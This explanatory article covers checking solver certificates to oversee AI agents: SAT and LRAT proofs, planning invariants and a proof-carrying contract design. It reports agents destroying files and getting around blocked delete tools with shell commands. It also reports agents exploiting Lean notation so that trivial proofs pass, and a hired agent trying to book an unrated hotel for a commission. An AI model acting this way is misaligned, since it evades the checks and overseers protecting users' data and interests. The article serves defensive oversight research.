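# Checking solver certificates in the oversight of AI agents

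## What solvers, certificates and checkers are

Certificate checking lets people rely on a computer's answer without relying on the program that found it. A solver is a program that searches for an answer to a formally stated problem. It returns the answer with a certificate, which is data that lets a second program, the checker, confirm the answer without repeating the search. The checker is usually far smaller than the solver, and it either accepts or rejects the certificate. Engineers have long used solvers to verify hardware and software. Researchers now propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which an agent may plan by any method, but its plan takes effect only after a checker accepts a certificate that the plan meets stated conditions.

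### Agents and their oversight

An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, for example to send a payment or delete a file. The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, gives it descriptions of the available tools. When the model writes a request in the right format (a tool call), the harness executes it and returns the result to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, meant to reach a goal. Some agents write out a whole plan before they start, while others choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last.

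Suppose a person with a nearly full disk tells an agent to free 20 gigabytes without losing any data. The agent can list, compare, move and delete files. It could free the space safely by deleting duplicates, or free the same amount by deleting the only copy of somebody's thesis. The two plans would look much alike in a log, since both are a series of delete commands.

Agents do make this kind of mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~", a character that also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory. Among the reports that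 made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of it. People are more likely to post about failures than about routine use, so the collection shows what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that the obvious safeguard, asking a person before every action, defeats much of the purpose of delegating. There is also good evidence that people stop reading the prompts. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal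 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. The AI company Perplexity also identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

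Paying closer attention would not fully solve the problem, because an approval prompt usually shows a command and the reader has to guess its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A second AI model can do the judging instead, and in Anthropic's experiment it did far better than the testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The judging model let 17% of them through, but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent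 to "clean up" a proposed code change, the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but this type of error matters for the disk task, because the right decision there depends on what "free some space" permits.

Model judges do worse when they have to decide whether a whole piece of work is right. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models score sequences of tool calls, then compared the scores with those of a rule-based program that had the correct sequence. On hard requests, when the models had no answer key, their agreement with the program was between 77% and 82%, regardless of model size. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that model judges agreed well with human annotators on several narrow checks but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions across a long log.

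Raising an AI judge's effort setting improves its accuracy up to a point. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude models to review 90 code changes written by agents, 55 of which were wrong in ways that ordinary tests had missed. The largest model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, which was the lowest rate for any model at any setting. These rates probably overstate the reviewers' errors, because the original request may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the 55 changes got wrong. The largest model's reviews cost about nine cents each on average, so accuracy was a bigger obstacle than cost.

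Model judges are still useful, and they clearly do better than a person clicking through prompts. But each approval is a judgment that may be wrong, and no one else can confirm that it is correct without judging the case again.

### What a solver does

Someone has to write a precise problem for the solver. The specification formally states what a plan must achieve or avoid. The encoding translates the task, its rules and its surroundings into the solver's language. For the disk task, an encoding could list every file with its size, record which files have identical contents, and describe what deleting or moving a file does. A specification could require that at least 20 gigabytes be free at the end, and that at least one copy of each file's original contents still exist somewhere.

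Solvers differ in the kind of problem they accept. A SAT solver works on formulas whose variables are either true or false. One variable might stand for "delete file A", another for "delete file B", and a clause of the formula might forbid making both true. The solver either finds values that make the whole formula true, which shows that it is satisfiable, or reports that it is unsatisfiable, meaning that no such values exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that can also include numbers, lists and other kinds of data, so they can express a condition like "the sizes of the deleted files add up to at least 20 gigabytes" almost directly.

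A planner takes a starting state, a description of each available action and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from that state. It might find that the agent should copy an archive to an external drive before deleting the original. A proof assistant is a program in which people or other programs write mathematical statements and their proofs in a formal language. A small core, the kernel, checks every step. Proofs in assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and Lean take more work to write, but they can establish very general statements, for instance that a clean-up procedure is safe on every possible disk.

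### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by hand would try 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would rule out twenty-two primes before reaching 83. Once given the answer, 83 and 97, they could confirm it with one multiplication. This check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a faulty program or someone dishonest. The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them grows quickly as the numbers get larger.

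A satisfiable formula can be checked in the same way, because the solver supplies the values and anyone can substitute them into the formula. But Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that when a solver reports "unsatisfiable", or that a solution is the best possible, there is nothing to inspect. Safety claims usually take this negative form. To show that a clean-up plan loses nothing, one typically asks the solver to find a circumstance in which the plan destroys the last copy of a file. The plan is safe if there is none, but a solver with a bug could wrongly report "none", and that report would look the same as a correct one.

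Negative answers can have certificates too. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The same problem arises when dividing files between two drives. The files are the points, the drives are the colours, and a line joins any two files that must not share a drive. If a division exists, the division is the certificate. If none exists, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of files, each in conflict with the next. With three files, placing A on the first drive forces B onto the second and C back onto the first, where it conflicts with A. The checker only has to confirm that the ring closes, that its length is odd and that the listed conflicts are real. The user doesn't need to know why every impossible case contains such a ring, or how the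 solver found this one.

McConnell and colleagues call a program of this kind a certifying algorithm. Given an input *x*, it returns an output *y*, as an ordinary program does, together with a certificate *w*. The checker accepts the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. McConnell and colleagues also require that a person be able to understand why *w* proves this, since a simple checker is of little use to someone who cannot see what its approval means.

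Earlier work on related ideas includes Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). According to McConnell and colleagues, Blum and Kannan were mainly concerned with checking programs in their standard form, which return an answer without a certificate, whereas a certifying algorithm is designed to output the extra evidence too.

McConnell and colleagues counted more than a hundred certifying algorithms, covering most of what an introductory course teaches. They also proved that every deterministic program has a certifying version that runs about as fast, provided that a formal proof of the program's correctness already exists. They concede that this construction is artificial, and producing the correctness proof is the hard part. In practice, certification depends on whether a problem has a natural certificate that is short enough to use. Certificates for the formulas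 that SAT and SMT solvers handle can be far longer than the formulas themselves, and researchers have designed proof formats that spare the checker from searching.

A checker is sound if everything it accepts is true in the chosen logic. A sound checker may still reject a correct certificate, for example because the proof uses a step that the checker does not support. Philipp treats such rejections as a loss of coverage that does not affect soundness. For oversight, this is the safer kind of error, because wrongly rejecting a plan leaves the disk full, while wrongly accepting one could erase everything on it.

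The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to mean what people take it to mean. It always includes more than the checker. In Philipp's system, it excludes the solvers and the AI agents that wrote the system's code, but it includes a proof assistant's kernel, compilers, the small programs that read input files, and human review of the specifications.

### From what people want to what happens

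A formal statement, a certificate and a checker's verdict connect, in that order, what people want to an action in the world, such as deleting files. This raises three separate questions: whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, and whether the formal model matches the world. A checker determines only whether the proof is valid.

The intent gap is the difference between what people wanted and what the formal specification requires, and proving that a plan meets the specification does not remove it. Suppose a specification allows the agent to delete any file that has an identical copy on the disk when the plan starts. A plan that deletes both copies of a photograph satisfies this rule, because each had a copy at the start. The certificate would be valid, but the photograph would be gone. Ciliberto and colleagues, who design contracts that bind agents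 through proofs, accept that enforcing a contract cannot correct errors in its terms. Philipp's system stops agents from altering a specification after review, but a wrong specification can still pass the review.

The formal statement also depends on a world model, the formal description of what each action can do. If the world model lists a shortcut as a second copy of the file it points to, a plan may delete the file and keep the shortcut. This can happen even when the specification is exactly what the person wanted, because the mistake is in the world model.

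Certificate checking handles faulty certificates well. If a bug in the solver or a forgery by the agent produces an invalid proof, a sound checker rejects it and no file is lost. If the solver runs out of time and produces no certificate, this only causes a delay. A fault in the checker is more serious, because an unsound checker can accept a proof of a false claim, and every later step then relies on that claim.

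A system can also fail after the checker reaches a correct verdict. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes connecting code that searched a checker's output for the word "VERIFIED". The checker reported failure as "NOT VERIFIED", so the code would have counted a failed check as a success. A file may also change between the check and the deletion. Or the agent may be able to bypass the check. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, shell commands escaped the rules that a harness applied to its own file tools, as when an agent whose deletion tool was blocked used the ordinary delete command instead. A certificate therefore protects the disk only if every way of deleting a file goes through the checker.

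## How a certificate about a plan is built and checked

Suppose the disk holds one 20-gigabyte archive, the computer has an external drive, and at each of two steps the agent can copy the archive to the drive or delete the original. Copying and then deleting is a good plan, and deleting without copying is a bad one. Confirming that a particular plan works is easy, but confirming that no bad plan exists is more complicated because the certificate has to cover every plan the agent might choose.

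### Checking one plan

A proposed plan is its own certificate, because the checker can simulate it in the world model. Many planners use a format called STRIPS, in which a state is the set of facts that are currently true. An action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set that it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible in a state *s* only if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and it leads to the state

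(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones. The checker computes one state after another and accepts the plan if the last state contains every goal fact. For the archive, copying adds the fact "backed up". Deleting has "backed up" as a precondition and adds "space free", which is the goal. The plan "copy, delete" passes. The plan "delete" fails at once, because its precondition is missing.

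The best-known program for checking plans is VAL, which validates plans written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. PDDL has types, templates for actions and logical conditions, so a real validator is much more complicated than the formula above. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) used Isabelle/HOL to define what makes a plan valid in a large part of PDDL. They proved that their validator accepts exactly the plans that meet this definition. The definition takes 50 lines, while the corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in another validator, INVAL. The comparison is rough because the three programs support different features, but a shorter definition is easier for a person to read and judge.

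The verified validator is still fast. On problems from planning competitions, its slowest run took 5 seconds, compared with 51 for INVAL and 0.6 for VAL. However, VAL crashed on 111 problems, and Abdulaziz and Lammich constructed invalid plans that it accepted. Their proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files, so the parser must still be trusted. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller did similar work for plans whose actions take time.

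A simulation covers one sequence of actions from one starting state. An agent that chooses each tool call after seeing the last result has no fixed sequence to simulate. The overseer also usually wants to know something broader, such as whether anything the agent may do can destroy the archive.

### Ruling out every bad plan of two steps

A SAT solver can answer this question for a fixed number of steps. The variable b0 means the archive has a backup before step 1, and b1 means it has one before step 2. K1 means the agent copies the archive at step 1. D1 means the agent deletes the original at step 1, and D2 means it does so at step 2. Copying at step 2 has no variable because it would be too late to help.

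| No. | Clause | Meaning | In the solver's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not b0 | There is no backup at the start. | `-1 0` |
| 2 | not D1 or b0 | Deleting at step 1 requires a backup before step 1. | `-3 1 0` |
| 3 | not D2 or b1 | Deleting at step 2 requires a backup before step 2. | `-4 2 0` |
| 4 | not b1 or b0 or K1 | A backup before step 2 was there already or came from copying at step 1. | `-2 1 5 0` |
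| 5 | D1 or D2 | The agent deletes the original. | `3 4 0` |
| 6 | not K1 | The agent does not copy at step 1. | `-5 0` |

In the file, the numbers 1 to 5 stand for b0, b1, D1, D2 and K1, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends each clause. Clauses 1 to 4 describe the starting state and the tools, including a delete tool that cannot run without a backup. Clauses 5 and 6 describe the bad plan. A solver that searches for values satisfying all six clauses is therefore searching for a way to delete the archive without copying it first.

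If we leave out clause 6, the solver can return an assignment with b1, D2 and K1 true and b0 and D1 false. The checker substitutes these values and finds at least one true literal in each of the five remaining clauses. The values describe the good plan, which is to copy at step 1 and delete at step 2.

With clause 6 back in place, no values work. A checker could confirm this by trying all 32 combinations, but with a hundred variables there would be about 10³⁰. Unit propagation avoids the search. Whenever every part of a clause but one is false, the remaining part has to be true. Here the checker uses the clauses in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6:

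1. Clause 1 makes b0 false.
2. Clause 2 then makes D1 false, because b0 is false.
3. Clause 5 makes D2 true, because D1 is false.
4. Clause 3 makes b1 true, because D2 is true.
5. Clause 4 makes K1 true, because b1 is true and b0 is false.
6. Clause 6 requires K1 to be false, which is a contradiction.

The whole certificate fits on one line in the LRAT format:

```
7 0 1 2 5 3 4 6 0
```

The 7 is the number of a new clause. The clause is empty because a 0 comes next, where its contents would be. An empty clause cannot be true, so deriving one shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. The remaining numbers are hints, which list the clauses the checker should use, in order, and the last 0 ends the line. The checker doesn't have to trust the hints, because it rejects the line if one of them fails to force a value or if the last one does not produce a contradiction.

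The certificate refutes only the formula that the checker receives. An agent that supplied its own formula could add the clause "not D2", and clauses 1, 2 and 5 would then give a valid contradiction that had nothing to do with the real tools. The overseer's software therefore has to generate the formula from the task, preferably with a proof that the generator is correct. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, wrote such a proof for a translation from planning problems to SAT formulas. They also used the translation to find cases where a leading planner wrongly reported that a problem had no plan of a given length.

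### DRAT and LRAT

Larger formulas rarely collapse through unit propagation alone. The solver has to guess values, run into contradictions and record what it learns from them as new clauses. Its certificate lists these learned clauses until it reaches the empty one, and the checker confirms each clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP). It assumes that the new clause is false and propagates until it finds a contradiction. The archive proof can also go this way, with an intermediate step:

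```
7 4 0 1 2 5 0
7 d 2 5 0
8 0 7 3 1 4 6 0
```

The top line adds the clause "D2", meaning that the bad plan would have to delete the original at step 2. To check this clause, the checker assumes D2 is false. Clause 1 then makes b0 false and clause 2 makes D1 false, so nothing in clause 5 can be true. The line with a "d" deletes clauses 2 and 5, which the rest of the proof doesn't need. The bottom line derives the empty clause, starting from the new clause 7.

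Deletions need no checking because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so it can't lead to a false refutation. Deletions save a great deal of memory. In a 491-gigabyte certificate that Szeider examined in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026), the clauses in use at any one time never exceeded 0.2% of those added.

Some useful steps add a clause that does not follow from the existing ones. For example, if two external drives are identical, a solver may assume that the archive goes to the one on the left. This excludes some solutions, but if there was a solution before, there still is one. Certificates justify such steps with a property called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). A clause *C* has this property if it contains some literal *l* (a variable or its negation) such that, for every existing clause *D* containing "not *l*", combining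 *C* with the rest of *D* gives a clause that passes the RUP check.

Clauses 2 to 5 of the archive formula give a simple case. They do not imply b0, since the agent could make the backup at step 1 instead. But none of them contains "not b0", so the checker has nothing to test and may add "b0". Any values that satisfy these clauses still satisfy them after b0 changes to true.

DRAT, a format that combines RAT steps with deletions, lists only the clauses and leaves out the hints. This makes it easy for solvers to produce, and the SAT competitions made it a requirement. But the checker may have to find and propagate thousands of forced values to confirm one clause. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced LRAT in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) to move this work out of the checker. They used a fast but unverified program to read the DRAT proof, find the forcing clauses and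 write them down as hints for a simple checker to follow. They proved two such checkers correct, one in the proof assistant Coq and one in ACL2. A bug in the unverified program can't cause a false acceptance, because the verified checker checks the LRAT proof itself. For the same reason, it does no harm if the program turns a faulty DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues thought that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down too much. The solver CaDiCaL now does so, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking LRAT proofs has become faster than solving with CaDiCaL. A checker can also read the proof while the solver is still running. For one 58.7-gigabyte certificate, Szeider measured 294 minutes for the solver alone and 347 minutes for the solver with a checker in Lean, an increase of 18%. Szeider also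 damaged both certificates and saved checker states in thirteen ways, for example by changing a single digit or cutting off the end. Every damaged input failed the check.

### What SMT proofs add

An SMT proof has to justify steps about numbers and data structures as well as steps about true and false. Suppose an agent may delete at most four videos of 3 gigabytes each and at most three photo folders of 2 gigabytes each. It can't free 20 gigabytes this way. If *v* is the number of videos and *p* the number of folders, the solver has to refute

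*v* ≤ 4, *p* ≤ 3 and 3*v* + 2*p* ≥ 20.

The certificate for this step consists of multipliers. Multiplying *v* ≤ 4 by 3 and *p* ≤ 3 by 2 and adding the results gives 3*v* + 2*p* ≤ 18, but the plan needs 3*v* + 2*p* to be at least 20. The solver may have found the multipliers by a complicated method, but the checker only has to multiply and add. Suitable multipliers always exist when linear inequalities have no solution even in fractions. Problems that have fractional solutions but no whole-number ones need extra steps, such as rounding.

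A full SMT proof joins many of these arithmetic facts to a SAT-style proof, which treats "*v* ≤ 4" as a variable that may be true or false. It also records how the solver simplified its input, since an error there would change the problem. The checker therefore needs separate rules for arithmetic, arrays, text and every other kind of data it supports, and each rule adds to the trusted base unless someone has proved it sound. SMT solvers use several proof formats, including Alethe, which the solvers cvc5 and veriT can write, but none is as widely shared as DRAT.

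A proof assistant can check the certificate, which leaves less code to trust but takes longer. lean-smt, which brings SMT proofs into Lean, evaluates the check in Lean's kernel. Szeider's tool for LRAT proofs runs its check as compiled code, which makes very large proofs practical to check but requires trusting Lean's compiler too.

### Invariants for plans of any length

The archive formula covers two steps. It does not cover a third, and an agent's session may run to hundreds of tool calls. A longer formula only moves the limit. An invariant removes it, because it describes a condition that stays true however long the agent runs. To certify that every reachable state is safe, the invariant has to meet three conditions:

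1. The starting state satisfies it.
2. If a state satisfies it, then so does every state that a permitted action can lead to from there.
3. No unsafe state satisfies it.

The agent starts inside the set of states that satisfy the invariant, no action leads out of the set, and no state in it is unsafe. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) uses such sets to certify that a planning task has no solution. If the task's goal is defined as losing the archive, a proof that the task is unsolvable is also a proof that the archive is safe. Whenever the task is unsolvable, a suitable set exists, because the set of all reachable states qualifies.

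An invariant can be true of every reachable state and still be too weak to pass the check. Suppose the copy tool makes a backup and switches on a flag, the delete tool checks only the flag before deleting, and no tool removes backups. The invariant "the original or a backup exists" holds in every reachable state, but it also allows a state in which the original exists, the flag is on and there is no backup. A deletion from that state would destroy the last copy, so the checker has to reject the certificate, even though the state can never arise. The certificate passes if the invariant also includes "if the flag is on, a backup exists". Copying preserves both parts, and the delete tool deletes only when the flag is on, so a backup always remains.

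The checker tests whether each action preserves the invariant. It writes the invariant once for the state before the action and once for the state after, then confirms that the "before" version, together with the action's preconditions and effects, implies the "after" version. This test can be hard for arbitrary formulas, but Eriksson and colleagues showed that it takes only polynomial time for several restricted kinds, including formulas whose clauses contain at most two literals. The repaired invariant is of this kind, since its clauses are "original or backup" and "not flag or backup".

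They also measured the overhead that certificates add to a real planner by running Fast Downward on 702 unsolvable tasks with and without them. The planner had 30 minutes per task, and the verifier had four hours. The rows show two heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal.

| Heuristic | Solved without certificates | Solved with certificates | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
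| Maximum heuristic | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Requiring a verified certificate thus eliminated 42% of the answers with the maximum heuristic and 30% with merge-and-shrink. Most of the failed verifications ran out of time. This was a first prototype, and Eriksson and colleagues had not tuned either program for speed, so the figures reflect the difficulty of getting started more than the limits of what is possible.

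Different heuristics also produce invariants in different kinds of formula, which a checker can't always combine efficiently. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert later designed a proof system that avoids this problem by collecting "dead" states, which no successful plan passes through. If the proof shows that the starting state is dead, the task is unsolvable. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, built a validator for these proofs and pointed out a gap in the existing validators. They rely on Fast Downward to turn a template such as "delete file *x*" into a separate action for every file. None of them checks this step, so a bug in it could produce a valid certificate for a different task.

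Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, used a different method for tasks whose actions take time. They translate the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. An unverified program searches the network and produces a certificate, which a verified checker examines. The translation is too complex to trust on inspection, so they proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, though their proof also doesn't cover the earlier step that turns templates into separate actions. As Nicodemus notes, this method can't certify the answers of existing planners, which don't produce the required kind of certificate.

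### Certifying that no cheaper plan exists

An agent may admit that its plan does some damage but argue that every alternative does more. If each action has a cost, the agent is claiming that no plan costs less than some bound *B*. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends invariants to certify such claims. The extended invariant describes pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it.

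Suppose copying the archive takes three minutes and deleting it takes one. The plan "copy, delete" takes four minutes, and the agent claims that no plan is faster. A suitable invariant is "if there is a backup, at least three minutes have passed, and if the space is free, at least four have passed". It is true at the start, when there is no backup and no free space. Copying adds three minutes, so the part about backups stays true. Deleting requires a backup, so at least three minutes have passed, and the deletion brings the total to at least four.

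The certificate expresses the invariant as a circuit of pseudo-Boolean constraints. These are inequalities over variables that can be 0 or 1, such as *x* + 2*y* ≥ 2. With *b* for "backed up", *f* for "space free", and *t*₃ and *t*₄ for "at least three minutes" and "at least four minutes", the circuit is

*r*₁ ⇔ (1 − *b*) + *t*₃ ≥ 1
*r*₂ ⇔ (1 − *f*) + *t*₄ ≥ 1
*r*₃ ⇔ *r*₁ + *r*₂ ≥ 2

Each line defines a new variable that is 1 exactly when the line's inequality holds, and later lines may use earlier variables. The output, *r*₃, is 1 when the whole invariant holds. Further lines define *t*₃ and *t*₄ from the binary digits of the elapsed time.

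The circuit comes with proofs of three lemmas. The initial state lemma is that the invariant holds at the start with cost 0. The inductivity lemma is that if the invariant holds before an action, it holds afterwards with the action's cost added. The goal lemma is that any goal state satisfying the invariant has cost at least *B*. The proofs use reverse unit propagation and a few rules for inequalities. One rule multiplies and adds inequalities, as in the SMT example. Another divides an inequality and rounds up, so that 2*x* + 2*y* ≥ 3 becomes *x* + *y* ≥ 2. VeriPB, a general-purpose checker, can check these steps. The surrounding verifier also confirms that the constraints describe the original task, which stops a planner from proving a bound for an easier task instead.

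Dold and colleagues show how to make A*, a standard search algorithm, write such certificates as it runs. They argue mathematically that this slows the search by at most a constant factor with the heuristics they study, but their argument doesn't establish how large that factor is. Nicodemus, writing in January 2026, found no implementation that could be used to measure it.

*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) has since given the theory a machine-checked proof in Isabelle. It covers the construction for A* and the soundness theorem, which states that a valid certificate guarantees the bound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the formal proofs up to the soundness theorem while Traytel steered them, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest with little intervention. Isabelle checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a reader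 who wants to rely on the result can focus on whether the definitions match those of Dold and colleagues.

### How long certificates can get

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so a task with 40 facts can have about a trillion. A plan can also be very long, even when the description of the task is short. For example, 30 facts can represent the digits of a binary counter whose actions can only raise the number by one. Going from all zeros to all ones takes more than a billion steps, and a checker that simulates this plan has to go through every step.

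Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Deciding whether a task is unsolvable is also PSPACE-complete. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate that a checker could verify quickly, that problem would belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates. Every problem in PSPACE would then belong to NP, making the two classes equal, which almost no complexity theorist expects. Wang and Abdulaziz point out that certificates of unsolvability can therefore grow exponentially with the task in the worst case.

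A proof's length also depends on the language it is written in. Ten files cannot fit on nine drives that hold one file each, but a SAT solver's certificate of this takes up 63 megabytes in Szeider's tests. In a language that allows counting, the proof needs only a few lines, because it can add up the ten files and compare the total with the nine drives. This is one reason to use pseudo-Boolean constraints in planning, where costs and quantities are common.

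The extreme case is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. Heule and colleagues proved in 2016 that this is impossible, and their DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Few people can store a file that large, let alone distribute it. The project's website offered a 68-gigabyte archive describing how to divide the problem into cases, but the link no longer worked when Szeider tried it in August 2026.

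A certificate that is checked while the solver writes it does not have to be stored. Szeider proved a result about number patterns from 25.9 terabytes of certificates without keeping any of them. The solver used 4,045 hours of processor time, and checking the certificates and turning them into a theorem took another 1,087. In a larger test, 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem all passed, but the version of the tool Szeider used could not combine those checks into a sound final theorem. Because the certificates are not kept, an auditor cannot inspect them later and has to trust the record of the check or run the solver again.

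Agents' everyday tasks can be much easier than this. The invariant that protects the archive has two short clauses, and the time needed to check it depends on the number of tools, not on how long the agent runs. For harder cases, an overseer can limit certificate size or checking time and refuse any action that lacks a certificate within the limit. This will block some safe plans, and the agent may have to choose a plan that is easier to justify.

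## Agents that must supply a proof for each action

An overseer can place the checker between an agent and its tools, so that a tool call runs only if it comes with a proof the checker accepts. Ciliberto and colleagues developed a design like this in October 2026. It adapts proof-carrying code, an idea from 1997 in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. In the 2026 design, the agent sends a separate proof with each action, covering only that action.

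The design is meant for people who delegate to their own assistant or hire an agent from another company. A hired agent may serve its owner's interests at the customer's expense, and the customer usually can't inspect the agent.

### The travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family and the agency sign a formal contract with three clauses, which must hold at every instant:

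- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

If *x* stands for the task's records, the clauses are

*x*.spent ≤ 2000,

*x*.disclosed ⊆ {consulate},

*x*.rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*.

No formula can define a pleasant hotel, so the parties agree on an "expert" to rate hotels. Here the expert is an AI model that looks at photos and reviews using a fixed prompt. For the purposes of the contract, its recorded answer is the hotel's rating.

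The contract also sets a goal of confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. A third party holds the agency's fee of 300 euros in escrow. Once the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the agency receives the fee without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It runs the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and gives it five tools, for rating a hotel, booking a room, downloading mail, sending the passport and settling the contract. The Airlock holds the escrow and the passport, so the agent can ask it to send the passport but never sees the passport's contents. Before signing, both parties can confirm which software the Airlock is running, so they don't have to trust whoever hosts it.

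### What the agent has to prove

For each tool, the contract models what a call can do as a relation *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which holds if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* could pass through state *s*′. A state consists of the facts that matter to the contract, such as the money committed so far. The STRIPS actions in the previous section each had a single outcome, but a real booking service may confirm, refuse or fail to answer. The model has to include all of these outcomes, the states in the middle of the call, and anything that other people might change during the call. It may also include outcomes that never occur, which can make it impossible to prove that a safe call is safe, but can't make an unsafe call acceptable.

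The agent usually sees only part of the state, which Ciliberto and colleagues call its view. The exact statement that it must prove before a call may run is the proof obligation. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies every clause, and call a state active if the contract has started and not yet ended. For a tool with model *D*, an input *i* and a view *v*, the obligation is that for every active state *s* that has view *v* and satisfies *C*,

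1. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one state *s*′, and
2. *C*(*s*′) holds for every state *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′).

Part 2, the safety condition, requires the clauses to hold whatever happens during the call. Part 1 prevents the agent from running a call that nobody has described. Without it, part 2 would be true automatically for any call with no outcomes in the model. The designers of a contract can also use part 1 to attach a condition to a tool. For example, the settlement tool has outcomes in its model only if the goal holds, so the agent can't collect the fee without proving that it has reached the goal.

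The obligation covers every state that fits the view because the agent can't tell which one is real. If the agent couldn't see how much it had already spent, it couldn't prove that another 900 euros would fit the budget, since it might already have spent 2,000.

The clauses act as an invariant. In the previous section, a single certificate showed that every permitted action preserves the invariant, whereas here the agent proves this for each call. In both settings, the proof can fail because the invariant is too weak. For example, if the archive's contract required only that the original or a backup exist, an agent that could see the backup flag but not the backup itself couldn't prove that a deletion was safe. The parties would have to add the missing clause or let the agent see more.

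The Airlock writes the obligation itself, using the contract, the tool models and the view. If the agent wrote it, the agent could prove something true but irrelevant, like the contradiction that came from an extra clause in the SAT example. An agent could do this more subtly in Lean, because a Lean file can redefine notation. If the agent's file redefined the text of the obligation to mean "True", a trivial proof would pass. Ciliberto and colleagues cite work by Paglieri and colleagues reporting that agents exploited notation in this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Building the obligation directly in the language of Lean's kernel prevents this, because the agent's notation has no effect there.

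### A rejected call and an accepted one

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an invented session. The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert has not rated the hotel yet. If the booking went through, the records would contain a hotel without a rating of at least 7, so part 2 of the obligation is false. A sound checker will therefore reject any proof the agent sends. The Airlock blocks the call and returns the reason as an error message.

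The agent can then correct its proof, change the call or try another approach, much as a programmer responds to a compiler's error messages. In the session, the agent asks for a rating of the Belvedere and gets 5. It asks again and gets 5 again, because the contract keeps the recorded rating. Otherwise the agent could keep asking until the AI model happened to give a higher number.

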